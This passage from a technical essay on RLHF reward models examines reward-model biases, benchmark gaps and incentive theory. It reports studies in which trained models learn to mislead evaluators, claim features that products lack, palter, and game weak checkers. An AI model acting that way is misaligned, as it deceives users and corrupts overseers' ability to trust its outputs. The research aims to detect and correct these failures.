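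To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the audit pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data.

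The change from 65.5% to 89.5% for structure is not evidence of this amplification. A choice rate of 65.5% corresponds to a weight of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this weight would score the structured version 0.64 higher on every pair that differed in nothing else, so it would favour that version 100% of the time. The share of pairs in which a reward model favours the structured version shows the direction and consistency of its weight but not its size, so measuring pass-through requires the average change in reward. The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence of a problem, because a reward model that faithfully copied these people's tastes would not produce them. However, the people in the audit did not label the training data.

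The team then tried counterfactual retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to this new version. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

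Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training them against both overcorrected. A developer should therefore compare how strongly the reward model and people favor a feature before deciding to lower its reward. The improvement for vagueness suggests that the models could detect it and had learned to reward it. The experiment does not show whether they detected it before retraining, because the team did not test their internal states.

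The human benchmark also limits what this audit can find. For four of the five features, the judges were online workers, whose pay implies about four minutes per judgement. A reward model that gave no weight to the bugs these workers missed would match their judgements perfectly. To apply the same retraining to a hidden feature, the developer would pair each correct program with its broken copy and use the hidden tests, not the raters' votes, to label the better one.

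### Rewards for invented details

These audits tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose the features instead. The model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests features that might raise the score. Other models then rewrite answers to include each feature. The search keeps the features that raise the reward but make the answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tries variations of them. WIMHF, described earlier, also finds features automatically, but it looks for them in raters' votes.

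Wang and colleagues audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The search covered 20 kinds of request and produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed the final statistical tests for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows some of the results. Ranges cover three rewriting models, and the last column gives the share of comparisons that the rewritten answer won under the judge, with ties counted as half.

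| What the rewrite added | Request | Change in reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented details | About an event that never happened | +2.52 | 16% |
| A quotation from an official, without a source | About an event that never happened | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Three spaces between words | Opinion on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

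The team tested invented details separately, after the search had found the quotations. The model rewards invented details about as much as it rewards lists in how-to guides, which add 2.30 points. A policy trained on this reward would get more reward by making up details, at least for requests of this kind.

The rewrite made the answer false but also more specific, which users normally want, so the result does not measure the effect of truth alone. The reward model may have added three points for the specific details and taken off half a point for their falsehood. A cleaner audit would use real events and swap a correct date or name for a wrong one, so that both versions were equally specific. If the reward stayed the same, the developer would know that the model gives truth no weight in such answers.

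Wang and colleagues mostly compared originals with single rewrites and relied on agreement between the three rewriting models. Checking for agreement protects against the quirks of one model but not against changes that all three tend to make, such as correcting errors in the original. The measured effect can depend heavily on the rewriter. For example, adding a false claim to have searched for the event raised the reward by 2.68 with one rewriting model and by 0.19 with another.

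Averages over many kinds of request can hide such effects. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, but lowered it by 2.20 for Python questions and by 3.68 for workplace emails. Lists made no difference on a broad mixture of requests. Context can also change how models weigh costs. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had language models choose between products, varying the price with the description fixed and the description with the price fixed. Adding context, such as that the purchase was a treat, changed how strongly the models responded to price and quality, and the changes differed between models. The study did not test reward models, but an audit of fee notices should still cover several ways of asking for a recommendation.

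The search is also likely to miss hidden features. In a test with artificial biases, it worked best when the feature appeared in only some of the sampled answers, and the first step cannot detect a feature that never appears. A model that reads the answers without running the code can miss a bug even if half of them contain it. For Python questions, the two final candidates were a section of notes and the closing "Hope this helps!", neither of which concerned whether the code worked.

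### What a benchmark score can hide

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 requests in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. It has no domain for code. In most domains, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones and is correct if the good one scores highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

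Some of the false answers used to test factuality are models' ordinary mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models judged each answer's accuracy. The team kept only answers on which both agreed, and people did spot checks. An error that both judges missed could therefore enter the benchmark as a correct answer.

Skywork-V2-8B scored 84.6% on factuality and 84.1 overall, which was the best result. These scores are compatible with its reward for invented details, because it failed on about 73 of the 475 factuality requests and the score does not show whether those failures had a common cause. The overall score is even less informative because it is a plain average of six domains. If the model had guessed at random on factuality, its average would have been 74.2, still enough for 16th place among the more than 100 reward models compared.

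Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the difference in scores. A reward model that took 0.15 off every buggy program would get every matched pair right, yet 25 extra words would make up for the bug. The domain with several correct answers comes closer to measuring the size of a penalty, because part of its score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. But it has only 102 requests, some as simple as naming a colour of the rainbow.

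A benchmark can reveal that a reward model gives too little weight to a less visible feature by making the worse answer look better. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models this way and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. Those models are now old, but the design still works. Such tests are needed because average scores can miss large changes. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, retraining cut disagreement with people on vague answers by more than 20 points but hardly changed the average score on the original RewardBench.

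For code, a developer could build a similar test from the programs with single bugs. She would add explanation to each buggy answer, a few words at a time, until the reward model scored it above the correct one. The number of words needed would show how heavily the reward model weights correctness relative to added explanation, and she could report it next to the accuracy.

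## What training does with an underpriced feature

When preference labels give a feature the wrong weight, they rank existing answers in the wrong order. The shop owner's buggy program wins a comparison it should lose, but no program gets worse as a result. When the reward gives a feature the wrong weight, it also changes what the policy writes next. If 25 extra words raise the reward as much as a correct program does, the policy gains by adding words wherever that is easier than getting the code right. Length then stops being a sign of careful code, and raters can no longer rely on it.

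### Splitting one unit of effort

The raters in the earlier model had informed weights of 1 on a visible feature v and 2 on a hidden feature h. Their votes showed weights of 1.45 and 0.5, because they noticed only a quarter of h and treated v as a sign of the rest. Now let a policy divide one unit of effort between the two features. The amount of each feature is the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. If the policy spends e on the hidden feature, its reward is

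w_v·√(1 − e) + w_h·√e

where w_v and w_h are the weights in the reward. The reward is highest when the policy divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. The true value of the result is v + 2h, whatever weights the reward used.

| Weights in the reward (v, h) | Effort on h | v | h | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (1, 2) | 80% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| Inattentive, but inferring nothing from v (1, 0.5) | 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
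| As in the votes (1.45, 0.5) | 11% | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| As in the votes, with a pass-through of one half | 3% | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

In the last row, the reward model has halved the price of h again, as in the audit of the shop owner's program.

Suppose the policy divided its effort evenly before training, which gave its answers a true value of 2.12. Training on the raters' weights makes the answers worse, even though the reward rises from 1.38 to 1.53, because v increases by 0.24 while h falls by 0.38. The raters had added 0.45 to the weight on v because answers with more v usually had more h, but the policy now writes answers with more v and less h. If the raters noticed this and stopped inferring anything from v, retraining on their new votes would raise the effort on h only to 20%, since they would still overlook most of h.

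These numbers depend on three assumptions. First, the features compete for a fixed amount of effort. If the policy could improve correctness without giving up anything else, underweighting it would do no harm as long as the weight was positive. Second, returns diminish at the same rate for both features. With constant returns, the policy would put all its effort into v, for a true value of 1 when 2 was possible. Third, training continues until the reward can rise no further, with no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

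With the penalty, the outcome depends on how the two features are correlated in the starting model's answers. Suppose both are normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The policy that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence then raises the average of v by (1.45 + 0.5ρ)/β and the average of h by (0.5 + 1.45ρ)/β. If longer answers already tend to have better code, ρ is positive and correctness improves along with length, even though the raters give it too little weight. Correctness gets worse only if ρ is below −0.34, and true value falls only if ρ is below −0.72. When ρ is zero, training on the raters' weights raises true value by 2.45/β, about half the 5/β that informed weights would give.

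A moderate amount of training on a wrong price may therefore mostly waste an opportunity. But the calculation assumes that ρ stays the same however far the policy moves, and a policy trained under a weak penalty may learn to make its output long and tidy in ways that have nothing to do with careful code.

### Pay for the task that an employer can measure

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost. Extra effort on one task can raise the cost of effort on another, making the tasks substitutes, or lower it, making them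 complements.

Suppose the employer can measure basic skills exactly but cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. An extra unit of effort is worth B₁ to the employer if it goes into basic skills and B₂ if it goes into thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay for basic skills then reduces to

B₁ − k·B₂

where k is the amount of effort that a teacher takes away from thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best rate is 0.4 if k is 0.3 and zero if k is 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, so that k is −0.2, the rate rises to 1.4.

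The formula also applies when the unmeasured task earns too little rather than nothing. If h earns 0.5 instead of its true value of 2, the best rate for v is 1 − 1.5k. The raters' weight of 1.45 is exactly right when k is −0.3, meaning that each extra unit of v brings 0.3 more units of h. The raters did expect answers with one more unit of v to have 0.3 more units of h, but their belief was about a correlation in answers they had seen, and the right rate depends on what the policy does when v earns more. If v and h compete for effort, k is positive and the weight on v should be below 1.

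Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to offer no incentive pay. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The result holds if how hard the builder finds the work depends only on his total effort, so that he can shift effort freely between tasks, if the job is worthless to the homeowner when he neglects the unmeasured part, and if he is willing to do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for finishing on time would then lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage.

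A policy meets these conditions only partly. A program that does not work is close to worthless to the shop owner, however tidy it is. The starting model also writes some correct code before any preference training, which is roughly like the builder's willingness to work for a fixed wage. But effort probably does not move freely between layout and correctness, because a model that cannot spot a date bug will not learn to spot one by writing fewer comments. Unlike the homeowner, a developer who has only votes also may not know which part of the job goes unmeasured.

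### Features missing from the objective

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract, since both require turning a broad goal into terms that can guide behaviour. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens when a machine pursues an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. They assume limited resources, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

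Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Suppose the site starts with 1 on each of these and 7 on each of the other two, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement quality at first raises utility, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. But the objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

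Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the loss has no limit. One condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes. Another condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Fully optimizing the objective then drives utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. In the website example, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

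The theorem does not cover a feature that has a low but positive weight. In the effort example, the policy still puts 11% of its effort into h when the weight is 0.5. With a weight of zero, it would put in none, and true value would be 1.00. The theorem is therefore most relevant to features with an attention share of zero, such as work that leaves no trace on the rater's screen. It also assumes complete optimisation, which a KL penalty or stopping training early prevents.

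Two remedies follow from the model. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to arrange when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective to include whichever attributes currently matter most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

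### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training changed both the correctness of a model's outputs and people's ability to judge them. They trained two models, each with about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other solved programming problems in Python.

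The team tried two reward models for the questions, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' later verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

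For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per output and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The team checked the verdicts on passages against those of readers without a time limit, and the verdicts on programs against a full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

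| | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so it is possible to work out roughly where the extra approvals went. In programming, approvals and wrong verdicts both rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the general reward, about 8 of the 9 extra points of approval went to wrong answers. With the specialised reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while approvals of correct answers fell by about 5.

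A comparison by Wen and colleagues suggests that the reward caused the change. When they trained on true correctness instead, with an otherwise identical method, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. Carelessness does not explain the change, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so the change was not due to a few gullible people either.

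Training can also lower the attention share, m. Suppose half of a model's bugs are fairly easy to notice (m = 0.45) and half are hard (m = 0.05), for an average of 0.25. If training removes 80% of the easy bugs and none of the hard ones, the average for the remaining bugs falls to 0.12. A developer who measured m on the starting model's answers would overestimate how well raters check the trained model's answers. The evaluators' results fit this pattern, although Wen and colleagues did not estimate m.

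### A shopping assistant that sells the wrong television

Customers usually discover a hidden cost when the bill arrives, unlike a hidden bug. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to test what happens when raters give their verdict before such a discovery. The hidden facts were product features and sometimes prices rather than small-print fees, but the customer was in a similar position.

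Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wanted the cheapest of three products that met it. The chatbot had a table of each product's price and eight features, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop with the better service. 10,000 of these choices served as training labels.

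Liang and colleagues scored the purchases separately. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

During training, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. With a separate reward model, Llama-2-7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought a product that did not meet their requirement. With direct preference optimization, the rating was 0.95 and utility was −0.51. Ratings also rose and utility fell in versions with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

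In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same shop to examine what the chatbot told customers. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied whether the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot's table listed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
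| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the chatbot's claims about a feature a much less reliable sign that a product had it. The three cases were equally common, so a product that the chatbot recommended for a feature had that feature 73% of the time before training and 39% of the time after. The second figure is only slightly above the 33% a customer would get by ignoring the chatbot, and a customer who had learned to trust such claims would now be wrong most of the time.

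The model still had the information. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. The index runs from 0 to 1 and rose by 0.285, so the claims depended less on that information.

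Paltering, the use of literally true statements that give a false impression, also became more harmful to customers. It was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. These two figures are less reliable than those in the table, because a language model labeled the paltering and the people who checked its labels rarely agreed with one another about such cases. Training raised the frequency of paltering by 57.8 percentage points in the shop, but by only 7.9 points on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios outside it.

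### Feedback after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues then had the simulated customer choose between the shops only after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement. They changed nothing else about the training. Utility rose to 0.18 with both training methods. Ratings fell to 0.41 with the separate reward model and 0.35 with direct preference optimization, because customers no longer gave high marks for promises that turned out to be false.

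To test this on people, the team recruited 200 participants. Each shopped in one scenario with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on one kind of feedback. They asked about features or prices, received prepared replies from that version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

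| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome. With about 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in immediate ratings runs from 0.33 in favour of the misleading chatbot to 0.23 in favour of the honest one. After participants learned the outcome, the honest one was ahead by 1.06. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have missed almost all of this gap. The misleading chatbot's customers overestimated what they were getting, which fits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

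Training on purchases also had small effects on tests for false statements. Accuracy averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on feedback given after the outcome.

The trained models in all these experiments had seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. The results show that training on immediate approval can cause this failure, but they do not show how large the effect is in current systems, which developers often train with both preference rewards and automatic checks.

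### Consequences that someone has to simulate

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people buy bad products to get a label raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcome. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said. For example, praising a television gains the chatbot nothing if the simulation ignores the praise. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, utility was still positive, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 with the separate reward model.

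This independence is easy to arrange in a shop, because a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims. It is harder for the shop owner's program, where the outcome depends on the answer itself. A language model that predicts the result by reading the code can miss the date comparison just as a rater does, and the policy would then be rewarded for code that looks right to that model. Running the program on suitable dates avoids this problem.

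The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Of the two internet plans in the earlier example, the one with the lower advertised price is cheaper over three months but more expensive over a year. A rater who saw only the first three bills would reward the assistant for recommending it. Liang and colleagues give a limit on this kind of error. If each later period counts for γ times as much as the one before, looking N periods ahead can misstate the difference between two options by at most

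γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible outcome in one period. With monthly periods and γ = 0.9, the largest possible difference between two options is 10R. The error can be as large as 6.6R after three months and 2.5R after twelve.

The simulated customer also needs to resemble a real one. In a separate test, its choice of shop matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%, and every scenario was a purchase with one clear requirement.

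### Consequences that never appear

Some features stay hidden even after the outcome is known. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. The chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome recommended one at $950 and did not mention another with adjustable racks at $770. The customer found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. Whether a cheaper dishwasher would have served as well is a credence quality, and the simulation revealed facts only about the product the customer had bought. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that revealed all the facts, which was possible because the shop was simulated and the experimenters had written the product data.

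In other cases, nobody has such a table. A program with a security hole that no one has attacked yet works as well as a secure one, so a rater who watches it run for a year will give both the same score. Likewise, a user who never comes across a better source won't mark an answer down for leaving it out.

Showing raters the consequences can reduce the effort a policy puts into credence features. Suppose a policy divides its effort among a visible feature, a feature that shows up in use and a credence feature, with true weights of 1, 2 and 2. Raters who vote immediately give them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the policy puts 17% of its effort into the credence feature. If raters see the consequences before they vote, the weights become 1, 2 and 0.5. True value rises from 2.45 to 2.62, out of a possible 3, but the credence feature's share of the effort falls to 5%. The shop owner could then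 get a program that handles October dates correctly but is easier to break into.

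## Correcting the labels and the reward

Raters who give feedback after seeing the outcome know something they did not know when they read the answer. Often, such facts can be supplied before raters vote. Developers can also ask raters a different question, reward the hidden feature without consulting raters, or change how votes are turned into scores.

### Giving raters the facts

The developer can show every rater what only the informed group saw in the disclosure experiment, such as test results, checked citations or the total cost of an offer. In that example, raters who saw the test results gave the bug four times as much weight.

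The amount of work depends on the feature. Adding up fees takes a few lines of arithmetic. Checking citations requires downloading the sources, which Seo and colleagues could not do for 37% of their pairs. The display should mark those citations as unchecked, because raters may take a blank for a pass. Tests take the most work, since somebody has to think of trying October dates.

For citations, the developer also has to give the reward model the result of each check, because the model cannot learn much from better labels alone.

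Where no test exists, a language model can write a critique for the rater. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques also helped with summaries people had written to mislead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to code with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that learned partly from bugs contractors had inserted into programs. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human reviewers' in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false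 reports.

Newer models still miss a lot. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones. If a rater adopted such verdicts, her attention share for these faults would be roughly the difference between the two rates, or 0.49. That is about twice the 0.25 of the unaided raters in the earlier example, but only about half of full attention. Training would then favour the bugs that the critic misses.

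### Asking a different question

Raters can judge correctness, clarity and length separately instead of only choosing the better answer. This draws their attention to correctness but does not reveal the bug. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts, but the crowdworkers still marked far fewer false statements than the researchers did.

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores for separate features improve a reward model for generated images. They used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others predicted up to twelve features, such as whether the image looked distorted or showed the requested objects, and then combined those predictions into an overall rating. The direct model was better at predicting ratings of new images. In a separate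 test, people compared images favoured by the direct model with images favoured by the twelve-feature model. They preferred each model's choice about a quarter of the time and were unsure the other half of the time.

Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with a fixed rule based on three features. Training on scores for those three features now worked better than training on the rule's overall verdict. Adding more features helped little, and using only features outside the rule made the predictions much worse. Feature scores can therefore help a developer who already knows which features matter, as with the shop owner's program. But an AI model supplied the scores in both experiments, so the results do not show how well people would score the features.

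Asking about each feature separately also takes longer. People needed an average of 53 seconds to compare two images overall, and a total of 186 seconds to compare them on eight features one at a time. At a fixed budget, the feature questions would yield fewer than a third as many rated pairs.

Another approach is to ask raters for reasons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues have people choose between two options, say which is better on each feature, and name the features that mattered. The method treats every feature they don't name as irrelevant to that choice. For example, if someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method swaps the two mushrooms' weights and keeps the label. If there are six features and the rater names only one, a single choice can produce up to 31 extra training pairs.

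The method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary voting to learn accurate rewards, both with simulated raters and in a study of 36 people. The gain was largest when few features mattered. Participants who gave reasons did not take significantly longer or report more frustration than those who only voted, but with 12 people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers also told participants how to score the mushrooms, and all the relevant features were visible.

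The same inference could do harm when a feature is hidden, because a rater's silence about a feature suggests indifference only if she knew how the options differed on it. Suppose a rater picks the shop owner's tidy, buggy program and mentions only its layout. The method would add a pair in which the tidy program is correct, the plain one has the bug, and the tidy one wins again. The tidy program has won once with the bug and once without it, so the two pairs together train the reward model to give correctness no weight.

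Developers can also send difficult items to experts, but they need a way to find those items. Selecting only items with close votes would miss the shop owner's program, which won 73% of its votes. They are more likely to catch it if they combine a random sample with items where a test or critique disagrees with the vote. Experts also need tools, because even the experienced developers in the study by Liu and colleagues often chose the worse program.

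Recorded response times can help identify votes to recheck. A rater who votes after 40 seconds has probably not run two programs on several input dates. A long response time is less informative, because the rater may have spent it reading the comments.

### Rewarding the hidden feature directly

When software can check a feature, the developer can add the result to the reward during training:

total reward = preference reward + c × check result

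The check result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the developer has to choose c. The audit of the shop owner's program found that a bug lowered the reward model's score by 0.15 and a hundred extra words raised it by 0.60, while informed raters valued a fix as much as 500 words. For a fix to be worth 500 words in the total reward, it must add 5 × 0.60 = 3.0. The reward model already adds 0.15 for the fix, so c is 3.0 − 0.15 = 2.85.

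Setting c by the friendly greeting instead of by length gives a different value. The greeting had a weight of 0.1 in both the labels and the reward model. Informed raters gave correctness a weight of 2.0, or twenty greetings, so a fix must add 2.0 and c is 1.85. This differs from the 2.85 found using length because the reward model exaggerates length. With c at 1.85, the policy gains as much from 333 extra words as from a fix. With c at 2.85, correctness has too much weight relative to greetings. If the developer first lowers the weight of a hundred words to the 0.40 in the labels, a c of 1.85 gives correctness the right weight relative to both length and greetings. If the developer later rescales the preference reward, they must also rescale c.

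An incomplete check complicates the choice. Suppose every correct program passes the tests, but so do 40% of the buggy ones. The difference in pass rates is 0.6, so c has to rise from 1.85 to about 3.1 to reward correctness by the right amount on average. The policy still gets 0.15 points from the preference reward for fixing any bug, but it gets the additional 3.1 only if the tests catch that bug.

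Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which the reward covered only the two simplest tests, shows where this can lead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer case, in which a weak AI model checked answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. The policy had learned, for instance, to satisfy part of a criterion and get credit for all of it.

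Checks can also discourage a system from admitting that it does not know. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and no answer earn 0, guessing raises the expected score even with a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared how often models declined to answer factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, trained mostly with automatic checks, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%). For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning reduced unanswered questions from 2,492 to 63, with almost no change in accuracy on the questions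 both versions attempted. But a version fine-tuned on examples of reasoning left only 76 unanswered, so automatic checks are not the only possible cause of the drop.

Some developers may prefer to use the check as a gate, scoring every failing answer below every passing one. They then do not have to choose c, but clarity cannot make up for a failed test, so tests that wrongly reject valid solutions do more damage.

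### Adjusting the statistics

The cheapest remedies keep the existing votes and change how much each one counts, or which patterns the reward model may learn from them.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to identify careless voters among an assistant's own users. The company shows each user answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. If the stronger model deserves to win a share μ of the comparisons, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

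1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

A user who clicks at random has an attentiveness, η, of 0 and picks the stronger model half the time. An algorithm estimates each user's η from past votes, and the company trains only on the votes of attentive users.

The votes alone do not determine η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or have an η of 0.2 if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. This may not be enough when the models are close. With 50 expert labels, an estimate of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.74, which includes 0.5, the value at which attentive and careless users pick the stronger model equally often.

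Filtering users works well for the earlier group, in which a quarter of the raters check everything and the rest check nothing. Keeping only the careful quarter would raise the better answer's share of the votes from 60% to 88% on pairs one unit apart. But sorting users takes many votes from each, because a quarter of those who click at random would still pick the stronger model at least 12 times in 20. If the stronger model also writes tidier answers, users who judge only by tidiness will look attentive, and the filter can keep them by mistake.

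Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust single votes instead of excluding users. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a rationality parameter β, which they calculate for each vote as

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the vote. β falls to one half when D reaches the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a vote with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05. When two answers have equal scores, a vote's effect on training is proportional to β, so three biased votes at 0.05 together have much less effect than one sound vote at 0.95.

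Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated the labels, and by default the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. They report that their method made the trained model choose the unbiased answer more often without harming its performance on unrelated tasks.

The improvement depends on information that was not in the votes. The language model had to recognise biased answers, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its judgements where they were systematically wrong. To discount a vote for the shop owner's buggy program, the model would first have to find the bug. Even then, the method could only ignore the mistaken vote, not count it for the other program, because β cannot fall below zero.

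A third adjustment discourages the reward model from using named visible features, or shortcuts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call their method PRISM, though it has no connection with the PRISM ratings dataset. For each pair, the loss is

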